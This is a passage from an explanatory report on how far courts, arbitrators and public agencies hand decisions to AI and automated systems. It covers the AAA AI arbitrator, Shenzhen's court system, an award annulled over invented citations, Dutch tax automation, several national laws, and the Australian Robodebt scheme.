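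Quiet departures from the law also have a drawback. In the accident case, the driver would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself. If a judge chose Nebraska law out of dislike for the cap but wrote only about the parties' connections to Nebraska, the driver could not challenge the real reason on appeal. The strongest realist position is therefore that judges should have discretion and explain openly how they use it. A model that never departs from a rule would not meet that standard either.

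### When the right answer is in dispute

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and the studies handled this differently. Klerman and Spamann wrote their own answer, which Posner and Saran partly dispute. Raina and colleagues used the Court's rulings as the correct answers, although a court can be wrong. Suttle and Lillis did not measure accuracy, because they chose cases on which judges had disagreed.

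*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* argues that comparing AI systems with judges is difficult in any area of law, even bail, where researchers can use real outcomes. Posner and Saran discuss a study of New York by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which estimated that a statistical model could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. New York judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Researchers can measure how many released defendants fled, but nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in jail would have. Most states tell judges to weigh several factors, and someone must decide how much each one counts before anyone can call a decision accurate.

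Volokh proposes judging an AI system by whether its opinions persuade experts. The AI and perhaps ten ordinary judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel, such as retired judges, would assess them without knowing who wrote which. If the AI's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's, a court could trust it with decisions. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The AI would start by drafting opinions for judges and be given more responsibility if it did well, as a junior lawyer is.

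This avoids having to agree on the right answer in advance, but the result could depend heavily on who sits on the panel. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, and about 90 agreements would be expected by chance. Experienced judges might agree more often. Volokh also argues that they are good at resisting manipulation, and that courts have no truly objective way of choosing human judges either. But even a reliable panel would mostly measure average quality, so an AI judge could score well and still fail badly in a rare kind of case.

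### Reasons, legitimacy, dignity and new law

Some objections would remain even if an AI judge passed every test. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that a system could predict a good judge's decisions perfectly and still be unfit to judge, because its output would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than from the kind of reasons that make a decision valid. Volokh replies that people often cannot tell why they reached a judgment either, and that the test should be whether the opinion justifies the result. The war-crimes experiment supports Volokh's description of human judges, but it does not fully answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi, whose objection concerns what a valid decision requires rather than how often judges meet that requirement.

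One objection concerns legitimacy: citizens have not given machines the authority to judge them. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept a judge they could not influence through appointments. Volokh thinks AI judges would generally need a constitutional amendment in the United States, and would first try them in arbitration, where the parties consent. An amendment would settle whether AI may judge, but people would still have to decide who chooses the model and approves each update. Choosing or updating the model could affect every case at once, whereas appointing a judge affects only that judge's cases.

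Some people object to AI judges on grounds of dignity, because they want a judge who can understand what it is like to lose a home or go to prison. Volokh answers that litigants need compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges, and that a panel could also test whether an AI's judgments are compassionate. His answer is enough if a hearing is only a way to reach a good decision. But if Ana also has a right to make her case to another person, good judgments alone can't satisfy that right. She might still give it up to get a decision next week instead of next year, which is a reason to offer her the choice.

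The last objection is that law develops partly because judges refuse to apply old rules. A court system that had always followed Kansas's damage cap would never have struck it down. Formalists can reply that legislators should change bad laws. Posner and Saran think human discretion is important to how the law develops, and in their earlier paper they suggest leaving low-stakes, mechanical disputes to AI, subject to review by human judges. Human courts could then keep developing the law, but only if the unusual cases reached them. An AI judge that applied the €1,200 limit correctly might not notice that Ana's case showed a problem with the limit itself, so she or someone else would have to appeal.

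## How much judging is handed to machines today?

AI systems already draft court judgments and arbitration awards, but a judge or arbitrator still has to sign them. In the experiments on AI judges, researchers let a model make the whole decision, while working systems divide the steps of a case between software and a person. How much judging the software does depends largely on whether the person forms a view before or after seeing the AI's draft.

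Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in February 2022 that the country's public sector had never had a project to develop an AI judge, or even the ambition. Its notice, titled *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, contradicted a March 2019 report in the magazine Wired that the ministry wanted an AI judge for small claims of up to €7,000. Other outlets repeated the story for years, and many people believe that Estonia built a robot judge. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps in the courts where possible.

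### An arbitration award drafted by AI

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to be bound by an arbitrator's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, the largest private provider of arbitration services, opened its "AI arbitrator" to real cases in November 2025. Every case also has a human arbitrator. The association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process.

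| Step | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Nothing | Both parties opt in, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration |
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources | The parties check the summaries and correct them |
| Case summary | Sets out the positions, the main issues and a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator receives their comments |
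| Analysis | Summarises the key issues, then analyses them | The arbitrator edits the summaries and comments on the analysis |
| Award | Drafts a proposed award | The arbitrator revises, signs and issues it |

The parties can correct mistakes in the AI's summary, but not in its analysis or draft award, which they never see. Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 for finished work, and the customer wants to deduct $12,000 for repairing a leak. If the summary leaves out the repair invoice, the customer can put it back. But if the AI later misreads the contract and concludes that the customer had only ten days to report a leak, only the arbitrator can correct the mistake before the award is final.

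The American Arbitration Association stresses that the AI does not decide cases, but under its rules for the process, both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. The law firm Dechert describes a more active arbitrator, who weighs the case summary and the parties' comments before directing the AI to write the analysis and the draft. The arbitrator can also reject the AI's analysis, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*. Even so, automation bias is a real risk, because the arbitrator can read a complete proposed award before committing to an outcome.

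The AI learned from arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 of the association's construction cases, and experts then refined it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026). This training should help it reason as construction arbitrators usually do, but it could also pick up any mistake that many of them shared.

The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. If ordinary arbitration of the roofer's claim cost $20,000, the AI process would save $7,000 to $9,000, which could decide whether a $40,000 claim is worth bringing. But the association measured these savings itself, and they don't show whether the awards are right. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* included similar figures three weeks before the system took real cases, so the figures began as test results.

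The system started with construction disputes and now also takes commercial ones, but only if there are two parties and the arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Relying on documents avoids having to decide which witness to believe, the part of judging that experiments have barely tested.

In March 2026 the association added a "Resolution Simulator". One party submits its side of a dispute and gets a non-binding decision based on the same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator's (American Arbitration Association, *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*, 2026). This can help people settle, because a party who learns that its case is weak may accept a reasonable offer. A party might also rewrite its arguments until the simulator decides in its favour, then submit that version to the AI arbitrator. All the models that Suttle and Lillis tested as judges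 could be persuaded, so the association would need to check whether such rehearsal works.

### The Shenzhen courts

The courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, use AI on a much larger scale. In June 2024 they launched a system built on a large language model, and by June 2026 it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The system also does smaller jobs than drafting judgments, so that figure is not a count of the judgments it drafted.

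Before a hearing, the system reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and identifies the disputed issues. It also suggests questions for the judge to ask, which the courts consider most useful for less experienced judges. After the judge reaches a preliminary decision, the system drafts the reasons for it. The judge then revises the draft and completes the judgment. In 2026 the courts added an AI agent that plans its own steps to answer a judge's questions from the case file.

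Eleven judges worked full-time to fit the system to their colleagues' needs. The system began with civil and commercial cases and now also covers criminal and administrative ones. China's Supreme People's Court has added it to a national case-handling platform and plans a general rollout after trials in 23 courts.

Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, has studied the system since its early days and interviewed about twenty judges and developers. Liu told Yicai that judges would keep deciding first for at least the next ten years, both because AI cannot yet judge facts, which may change as models improve, and because of a rule that only judges are responsible for judgments. Under the Supreme People's Court's guidance, AI may not replace a judge's ruling however advanced it becomes, and judges may use its output only for reference. Judges remain answerable for life for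 the quality of their cases.

This order protects the judge's independence better than showing the judge a finished draft first. But the AI still summarises the facts before the judge decides anything, so a summary that omits Ana's back pay could mislead the judge.

Having AI write the reasons also removes a check on the judge's first impression. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) includes an observation by Quebec's Court of Appeal that judges often discover that a decision is wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. A judge who had to write out why Ana was over the limit would need to explain how a salary of €900 became €1,400, whereas the AI can produce a fluent paragraph about the limit without addressing the discrepancy.

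Liu calls this danger an "echo of bias". The AI supplies well-organised arguments for whatever the judge first thought, so the better it writes, the more firmly the judge may hold a mistaken view. Liu says there is not yet enough evidence for this worry. A court could test it by giving judges the same difficult files and asking half to write their own reasons and half to edit the AI's. The worry would be justified if those who wrote their own changed their minds more often.

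Judges who handle small loan disputes have shown little interest in the system, because those cases rarely need complicated reasoning. This weakens the argument that high volume makes AI drafting necessary, since that argument is usually about simple, repetitive cases like these. Other judges value the system's memory. One who handles complex company cases told Liu that the AI does not forget, whereas a person may overlook a detail even after writing everything down.

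### Where courts draw the line

In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales set out its policy in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. AI may support judges' decisions but, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reports, may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must verify and approve any AI-generated material and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which keep data in the UK and have no web access.

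English pilots have focused on lower-risk work, such as transcribing hearings, redacting documents, summarising files and building chronologies. Even a chronology involves some judgement about evidence, because someone has to choose which events matter. Using AI to draft a judge's reasons, as Shenzhen does, would be hard to fit within the English policy. Judges who revise a draft arguably make its reasoning their own, but on a strict reading the AI has displaced the judge's reasoning as soon as it writes the first version.

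In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India adopted a policy that bars judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings, grant relief, or write orders or judgments. The courts must also record every use of an AI tool and how a person checked the result. The Canadian Judicial Council forbids judges to delegate their decisions to a computer program, whatever its capabilities.

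The EU's AI Act allows these tools but regulates them. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The same applies in arbitration if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. High-risk systems must meet extra requirements, including human oversight, and the Act's preamble says that final decisions must remain a "human-driven activity". Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not classified as high-risk. An EU court could therefore in principle use a drafting system like Shenzhen's, if the system met the high-risk requirements and a judge made the decision.

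### What an appeal can repair

An appeal court can correct a bad AI draft without knowing that AI wrote it, because the court examines whether the ruling is right. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals in the United States threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The wife got a new hearing.

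The loser in an arbitration usually has much less protection. In Quebec, nobody can appeal an award. A court can set it aside only on a short list of grounds, such as that a party could not present its case, the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, or the result is contrary to public policy. The court may not review whether the arbitrator got the law right, so even a legally doubtful award stands.

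In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court applied these rules to an award that appeared to be AI-written. A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The arbitrator rejected the claim because the contract allowed 90 days to give notice after the health authority's refusal, and the provider's association had taken nearly three years. In support, the arbitrator cited an article that could not be found, and three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award that did not exist.

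The provider and its association first argued that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy. The court rejected this, partly because it could not review the arbitrator's reading of the law. It accepted their other argument, that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make the decision. Since every legal source behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was fictitious, the court concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision to AI and failed to review the result. It set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

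Invented sources prove that the arbitrator did not check them. They are weaker evidence that the arbitrator did not decide the case, since an arbitrator could decide at the hearing and use AI only to write the reasons. The court replied that the sources were central to the reasoning, so a proper check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

The original result may still have been correct. The court noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement, so a new arbitrator could reject the claim again. It also said that a court hearing a full appeal might uphold a sound decision despite such a procedural breach. The two remedies therefore address different problems under Quebec's rules, roughly as follows.

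| Problem with the signed draft | Full appeal | Request to set aside an award |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the law but cites real sources | Can correct it | Usually cannot |
| Overlooks an important document | Can correct a clear error | Usually cannot |
| Cites invented sources but reaches a sound result | May let it stand | May annul it |
| Reads well, but no person considered the case | May let it stand | May annul it if the loser can prove this |

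In the roofer's case, the AI misread the contract, which is the kind of error in the top row. The customer could not see the mistake before the award and could not easily correct it afterwards, because US courts review awards on narrow grounds. The human arbitrator's check would be the only real safeguard. The customer would also find it harder to complain of delegation than the care provider did, because both sides had agreed to let the AI make a preliminary decision. The customer would have to show that the arbitrator never properly reviewed that decision.

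### A judge accused of outsourcing a ruling

A person who loses in court usually cannot sue the judge, even if the judge left the whole decision to AI. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips accused a Nevada state judge, Mari Parlade, of relying "wholly on artificial intelligence" for a ruling. A US federal court dismissed the lawsuit on 12 August 2026 (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*).

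US judges have immunity from such lawsuits even when they make mistakes, exceed their authority or act maliciously. They lose it only if the act was not judicial or if they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act. But the court looked at the kind of act, and found that immunity applied because issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job.

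Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether judges may do so. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the accusation. The ruling also comes from a single trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

Under its reasoning, a judge who signs an unread AI draft nevertheless has the same protection from lawsuits as one who spends a week on the case. The usual justification is that judges could not decide freely if every losing party could sue them, and that appeals are the proper way to correct their mistakes. But someone who cannot afford to appeal, or has no right to, gets neither a corrected ruling nor compensation.

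### Does a signature show independent judgement?

A signature shows who is responsible for a ruling, but not whether that person thought about it. In Quebec, the invented sources revealed the problem. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI without such mistakes. Better software will make detection harder. Shenzhen's system looks up laws in an official database, which Liu says makes false citations very unlikely. This improves the judgments but also removes the clearest sign that a judge has not checked the draft.

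Better records could provide other evidence. A judge could write down a provisional outcome and brief reasons before seeing any AI draft, and the system could record the time. The system could also keep the AI's draft alongside the signed version and log which documents the judge opened. A named person could confirm that each cited source exists and supports the point it is cited for. Kerala's policy already requires part of this.

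None of these records is conclusive. A judge can open a document without reading it, or change thirty words to look diligent. If arbitrators alter the outcome in only 4 of 200 drafts, the drafts may be very good, or the arbitrators may be approving whatever they get. As a test, other arbitrators could decide 50 of the same cases from the documents without seeing the AI's work. If they disagreed with the signed awards no more often than arbitrators disagree with each other in ordinary cases, the low rate of changes would be reassuring. The American Arbitration Association could run this test fairly easily because its AI cases have no live witnesses.

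Records of this kind can conflict with the secrecy of deliberations, which the Quebec court treated as one reason arbitrators must write their own decisions. If the losing side could read every provisional note, judges might stop writing honest ones. Courts could keep the records sealed and let a reviewing court open them when the loser has a specific reason for doubt, such as a cited source that does not exist.

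Publishing judgments would help outsiders spot problems that a single litigant cannot see, such as the same faulty paragraph in hundreds of rulings. Liu wants Chinese courts to publish all their judgments. Yicai reports that they put 19.2 million online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and about 11 million in 2025. Arbitration awards are usually private, so outsiders have much less chance of finding a mistake that an AI arbitrator repeats.

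## Which decisions do public agencies already leave to machines?

Public agencies let software make many routine decisions, such as tax assessments and child benefit awards, without an official looking at the case, whereas courts that use AI still need a judge to sign each ruling. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year in the Netherlands. Much of this software applies fixed rules, but governments are now adding AI agents, which so far mostly assist staff.

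### One tax assessment, from payslip to objection

A Dutch income tax assessment starts with the employer, whose payroll software calculates the tax on each salary, withholds it and pays it to the state. The wage data reach the tax authority through the agency that runs employee insurance. The tax authority fills in the employee's return with all the data it already has and calculates the tax. The employee checks the return, corrects it if necessary and signs it digitally. Software then applies fraud-risk rules. It decides on the returns that raise no concern and passes the rest, about 1.1 million a year, to officials.

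Under Dutch law, anyone who disagrees with the assessment can object, which obliges the agency to reconsider it, and can then go to the administrative court without a lawyer (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*).

Suppose Ana, the invented claimant, lives under such a system. Her employer reports €16,800, including the €6,000 in back pay. She recognises the figure on her pre-filled return, signs, and receives a correct tax assessment. In the Dutch system, the assessment also sets a person's official income, which goes into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested benefits. The housing benefit agency takes the €16,800, divides it by twelve and refuses her claim. Objecting to the tax assessment would not help Ana, because it is correct. She has to persuade the benefit agency that another agency's correct figure means something different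 under the housing benefit rules.

The pre-filled return gives Ana a chance to catch ordinary mistakes. If her employer reported the back pay twice, the return would show €22,800. If she corrected it, her return would conflict with the employer's data, and a risk rule could send it to an official. If she missed the mistake, the return would match the data and the computer would probably accept it. An estimated 3.5 million people in the Netherlands pay wage tax but do not have to file a return. Their income goes straight into the database, so they do not get this chance.

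### When automation helps citizens

Pre-filled returns spare people from copying out figures the state already has. Dutch child benefit goes further, because parents hardly need to apply. When a municipality registers a birth, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays the benefit. Its software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of cases in a scheme with just under 2 million claimants. The payment rises automatically after the birth of another child. Families who would never have filled in a form can receive money they are legally entitled to.

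Officials with more freedom did not always treat people better. Before automation, Dutch officials who awarded student grants sometimes gave women less on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree. A program makes such distinctions only if someone builds them in or it learns them from past decisions.

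The Dutch figures are about a decade old, and they measure how much the computers decide, not how often they are right. Automatic payments can also make errors harder to notice. For example, child benefit changes when a child turns 6 or 12, but parents receive the decision only if they ask for it. Few governments collect better evidence on AI. Only 10 of 36 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, measure the effects of their governments' AI uses (OECD, *Adopting and governing AI in government*). Half of them say that evidence of potential savings informs their decisions to adopt AI.

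### How a risk filter chooses cases

A risk filter selects which cases an official sees. Some filters use simple rules, such as "send any return whose deductions have doubled since last year". Others calculate a score for each case and send the official every case that scores above a threshold. In the child benefit system, officials received cases that the software had tagged as a fraud risk, and cases with an international element for which the database lacked information.

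The threshold depends partly on how many staff the agency has. Suppose a tax office receives 100,000 returns, of which 5,000 contain an error. Its filter gives each return a score from 0 to 100. An official spends half an hour checking each return that scores above the threshold and always finds any error. Each official works 1,500 hours a year.

| Threshold | Returns an official reads | Errors found | Errors missed | Officials needed |
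|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 1 |
| 60 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 30,000 | 4,200 | 800 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 adds about 2.3 hours of work for each extra error found. Lowering it again to 40 adds more than eight hours for each one, because the remaining errors are scattered among many correct returns. A lower threshold also means that more taxpayers with correct returns may have to send in receipts or wait longer for a refund. At a threshold of 80, half of the returns that officials read are correct, compared with 86% at 40.

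If budget cuts leave this office with one official, its manager will have to raise the threshold from 60 to 80. Software will then decide 7,000 returns that an official would have read. The tax law stays the same, so parliament does not have to vote on the change, and the 7,000 taxpayers are unlikely to hear about it.

Lowering the threshold helps only with the kinds of error the filter is designed to detect. The Dutch tax rules are designed to detect fraud, and someone who has paid too much does not resemble a fraudster. If Ana missed the doubled back pay, a fraud filter could give her return a score near zero, and she would overpay whether the threshold was 80 or 40.

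Random checks can reveal such errors. With the threshold at 60, the invented office decides 90,000 returns automatically. If officials read 1,000 of these at random and find 22 errors, the office can estimate that the 90,000 returns contain about 2,000 errors. It can also see who made the errors and whom they favoured, and add a rule for overpayments.

### From the counter to the code

Officials who deal directly with the public have always made some policy themselves. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, called them "street-level bureaucrats" in 1980. Rules never fit every situation, so these officials have to decide how to apply them to each person. Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers have moved much of this power to the people who design the systems.

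"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" uses Dutch student grants to describe how decisions moved from officials to software. In the original street-level agency, officials often knew the students and judged for themselves who was poor or gifted enough for a grant. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. As they took over more steps, officials became "screen-level" bureaucrats, who entered data into fixed forms and had less and less room to depart from the program. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the software decides the ordinary cases, and the key people are systems analysts and software designers, who never meet an applicant.

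Designers have discretion because someone must turn the law into instructions that a computer can follow. If the law does not say how to work out a claimant's monthly income, a programmer may choose to divide the yearly total by twelve, perhaps because the yearly total is the figure in the database. While a caseworker's choice of method would affect only their own files, the programmer's applies to every claimant, much as a regulation would, but without a vote or public consultation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, used similar averaging.

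The older controls were designed for officials. A superior had to sign unusual decisions, and municipal social services used to have legal staff check decisions before they went out. Zouridis and colleagues report that managers in system-level agencies check only how many decisions are made. A court can still overturn a decision, but it too has less room for judgement because automation requires very detailed rules. Governments have also adapted laws and harmonised legal concepts to suit the software.

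Better oversight would therefore have to start before the software decides its first case. Lawyers could check how the programmers have interpreted each rule, and the agency could publish those interpretations. It could also run old cases through every new version of the software and have an official examine any result that changed. This puts people over the loop, where one correction can help thousands of claimants. But test cases reveal an error only if they include the situation that causes it. An agency that tested its software on 500 people with steady salaries would not discover the back-pay problem.

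Frequent software updates make legal checks harder. By 2020, small self-organising teams of engineers were continually proposing new applications and links between systems, and their discretion seemed to have grown since 2000. If a team changes the software every week, a yearly legal audit will examine the combined result of about 50 changes. Data analysts have also gained influence, because they work out which kinds of cases belong in a risk category.

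Some discretion stays with front-line officials. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that technology had hidden this discretion rather than moved it. An official who thinks the program will treat a claimant unfairly may be able to change the result by entering the facts differently. This can prevent unfair treatment in an unusual case, but it also makes the records less reliable and hides the program's fault from its designers. The theory best fits large agencies that process taxes, benefits and fines. Zouridis and colleagues do not claim that it fits schools, social work or courts as well.

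### What Germany, Finland and Italy allow

Germany and Finland allow full automation under certain conditions, whereas Italy's AI law keeps a person in charge of every decision.

| Law | What software may decide | What keeps a person involved |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (2017) | Decisions that another legal provision allows agencies to automate, if they involve no discretion or margin of judgement | Officials keep all decisions that require judgement, and the agency must consider relevant facts that the automatic process would miss |
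| Finland, amended Administrative Procedure Act (2023) | Cases that need no individual assessment, or in which a person has already made that assessment | A person affected can ask for a free review, which software may not decide |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Nothing by itself, because AI may only support decisions | A person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible |

The German rule excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgement. An agency has discretion if the law lets it choose what to do, for example whether to close a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules or only fine it. It has a margin of judgement if courts largely accept its assessment, as with the grading of a state exam. Neither applies to Ana's claim, because whether the €6,000 was back pay is a question of fact with one right answer. A rule like Germany's would therefore not prevent software from deciding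 her case and getting it wrong. The duty to consider additional facts protects her better, if she knows which fact matters and has somewhere to write it.

German tax law has its own rules that deal with that problem more directly. The return must include a field where taxpayers can give reasons for an official to look at it, and using the field takes the return out of full automation. Tax offices must also check a sufficient random sample, let officials select cases themselves and regularly review whether the filter works. But they may keep the filter's details secret if publishing them could endanger uniform and lawful tax collection, so taxpayers cannot easily find out whether a threshold has changed.

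Finland requires people to write the decision rules in advance, which in effect excludes systems that learn their own rules from past cases. An agency must also formally approve an automated process before using it, so there is a record of who made that decision. The agency need not offer a review if it grants what the applicant asked for. That exception makes sense for a family that receives the full child benefit it claimed, but a person reviews a refusal only if the applicant asks.

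Italy's law covers AI, so it probably doesn't apply to programs that only follow rules written by people. Other Italian rules cover those programs. The 2023 procurement code, for instance, requires a human contribution that can check, validate or reject an automated decision. Italy's approach looks the strictest, but an official who approves AI recommendations without examining them could still satisfy the wording.

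### Agencies turn to AI agents

AI agents are harder to fit into these laws than tax software because they choose their own steps. A group of officials from several governments published its first analysis of the problem in September 2026 (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, *Governing with agentic AI*). The group explains that a person sets an agent's goal and boundaries but does not direct each step. Its members, who speak for themselves and not for the OECD, think that agents could be valuable but that their capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The OECD figures on current AI use support their concern, since only 8 of 36 countries reported a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

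The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the new system, which gives them a reason to launch agents before testing is finished.

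The first four agents, launched in May, do much less than the announcement suggested. They help with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, and the government describes them mainly as tools for its staff (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*). The tax agent, for example, improves data checks and reviews of tax returns. Middle East AI News reports that 50 federal bodies began 90-day projects in June to build their own agents.

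On 25 November 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. According to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, the government wants to train 80,000 employees, cut the time that operations take by at least half and improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%. It will be hard to tell whether the government has met the last target unless it first measures its current performance and publishes the result. If 5% of decisions are wrong now, for example, a 90% improvement could mean reducing that to 0.5%. Mira, an assistant that lets people request services in their own words, is due in March 2027.

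The strategy now refers to operations "supported by" agents, so a tax office where every auditor uses an agent but still makes every decision could count towards the 50%. A decree-law that the Cabinet issued in December narrows the plan further, as Al Amir explains in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. It lets AI analyse cases and make recommendations but not exercise an agency's discretionary powers. Human oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy, and agencies must tell people if AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them.

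This resembles the German rule, except that Germany requires another legal provision to permit automation for the type of decision, while the UAE decree lets federal bodies use AI in their decisions without an amendment to each law. The decree's effect will depend largely on the detailed regulations that the Cabinet has yet to issue, and on who decides whether a power is discretionary. If an agency can decide this itself, it could classify a difficult decision as routine to meet the 50% target.

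Albania went furthest in title when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama legally responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Diella's documented work is limited to helping people find services and obtain official documents on the e-Albania website, where it began as an assistant in January 2025. According to the government, it had helped to issue about 36,600 documents by the time of the appointment.

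Issuing a certificate from a register is easy to automate, because the record is either there or not. Awarding a contract involves comparing price, quality and the risk that a firm will not deliver. An AI system could score the bids without being influenced by bribes or personal connections, but a person still writes the specification. If an official requires a road builder to own a machine that only one local company has, even an impartial system will give that company the contract.

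## What happened when automated administration went wrong?

In three well-documented failures, officials adopted a bad rule, and their agency applied it to thousands of people and kept using it for years after someone had explained what was wrong with it. Two of the three agencies made the same mistake as the fictional agency that refused Ana's housing benefit. They treated a person's total income over a long period as if it had come in evenly.

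### Robodebt

Australia paid unemployment benefit fortnightly and reduced it according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, that checked those earnings against yearly tax data. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how software divided a person's yearly pay by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who could not explain it received a demand for repayment.

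Suppose Ben, a single 30-year-old without children, earned A$13,000 between July and December 2017 and then lost his job. From January to June 2018 he received Newstart, the unemployment benefit at the time, and correctly reported no income. According to YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September*, the full rate was A$538.80 a fortnight. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The calculation below ignores small rate changes during the year.

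| Each fortnight, January to June | Ben's real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 |
| Reduction for income from A$104 to A$254 | A$0 | A$150 × 0.5 = A$75.00 |
| Reduction for income above A$254 | A$0 | A$246 × 0.6 = A$147.60 |
| Benefit due | A$538.80 | A$316.20 |

The difference is A$222.60 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, it becomes a debt of A$2,893.80, although Ben owed nothing.

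Ben could clear the debt by proving when he had earned the money. But the department pursued debts as far back as 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips that were at least five years old. The tax policy site Austaxpolicy points out that averaging did not suit people without regular full-time hours, or students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

According to the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, in part by taking tax refunds and money in bank accounts. An overall error rate is hard to give. Some people did owe money once the department recalculated their debts from their real earnings. But the law required it to use those earnings, so a debt based only on average earnings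 had no legal basis, even if the amount happened to be right.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was advised in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The version of the plan that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary, so parliament never voted on the method.

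The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. A royal commission had also criticised Morrison in its 2023 report. In passages that Beach quotes, it found that he let a misleading proposal go to Cabinet without asking why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Morrison's conduct was not corrupt.

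Staff involvement did not solve the problem either. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a "manual intervention" programme among the scheme's versions. The royal commission later recommended consulting front-line staff on new programmes and giving them a better way to report problems.

By the end of 2016, the press and the public were criticising the scheme, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements. The responsible minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The royal commission called this an abuse of power.

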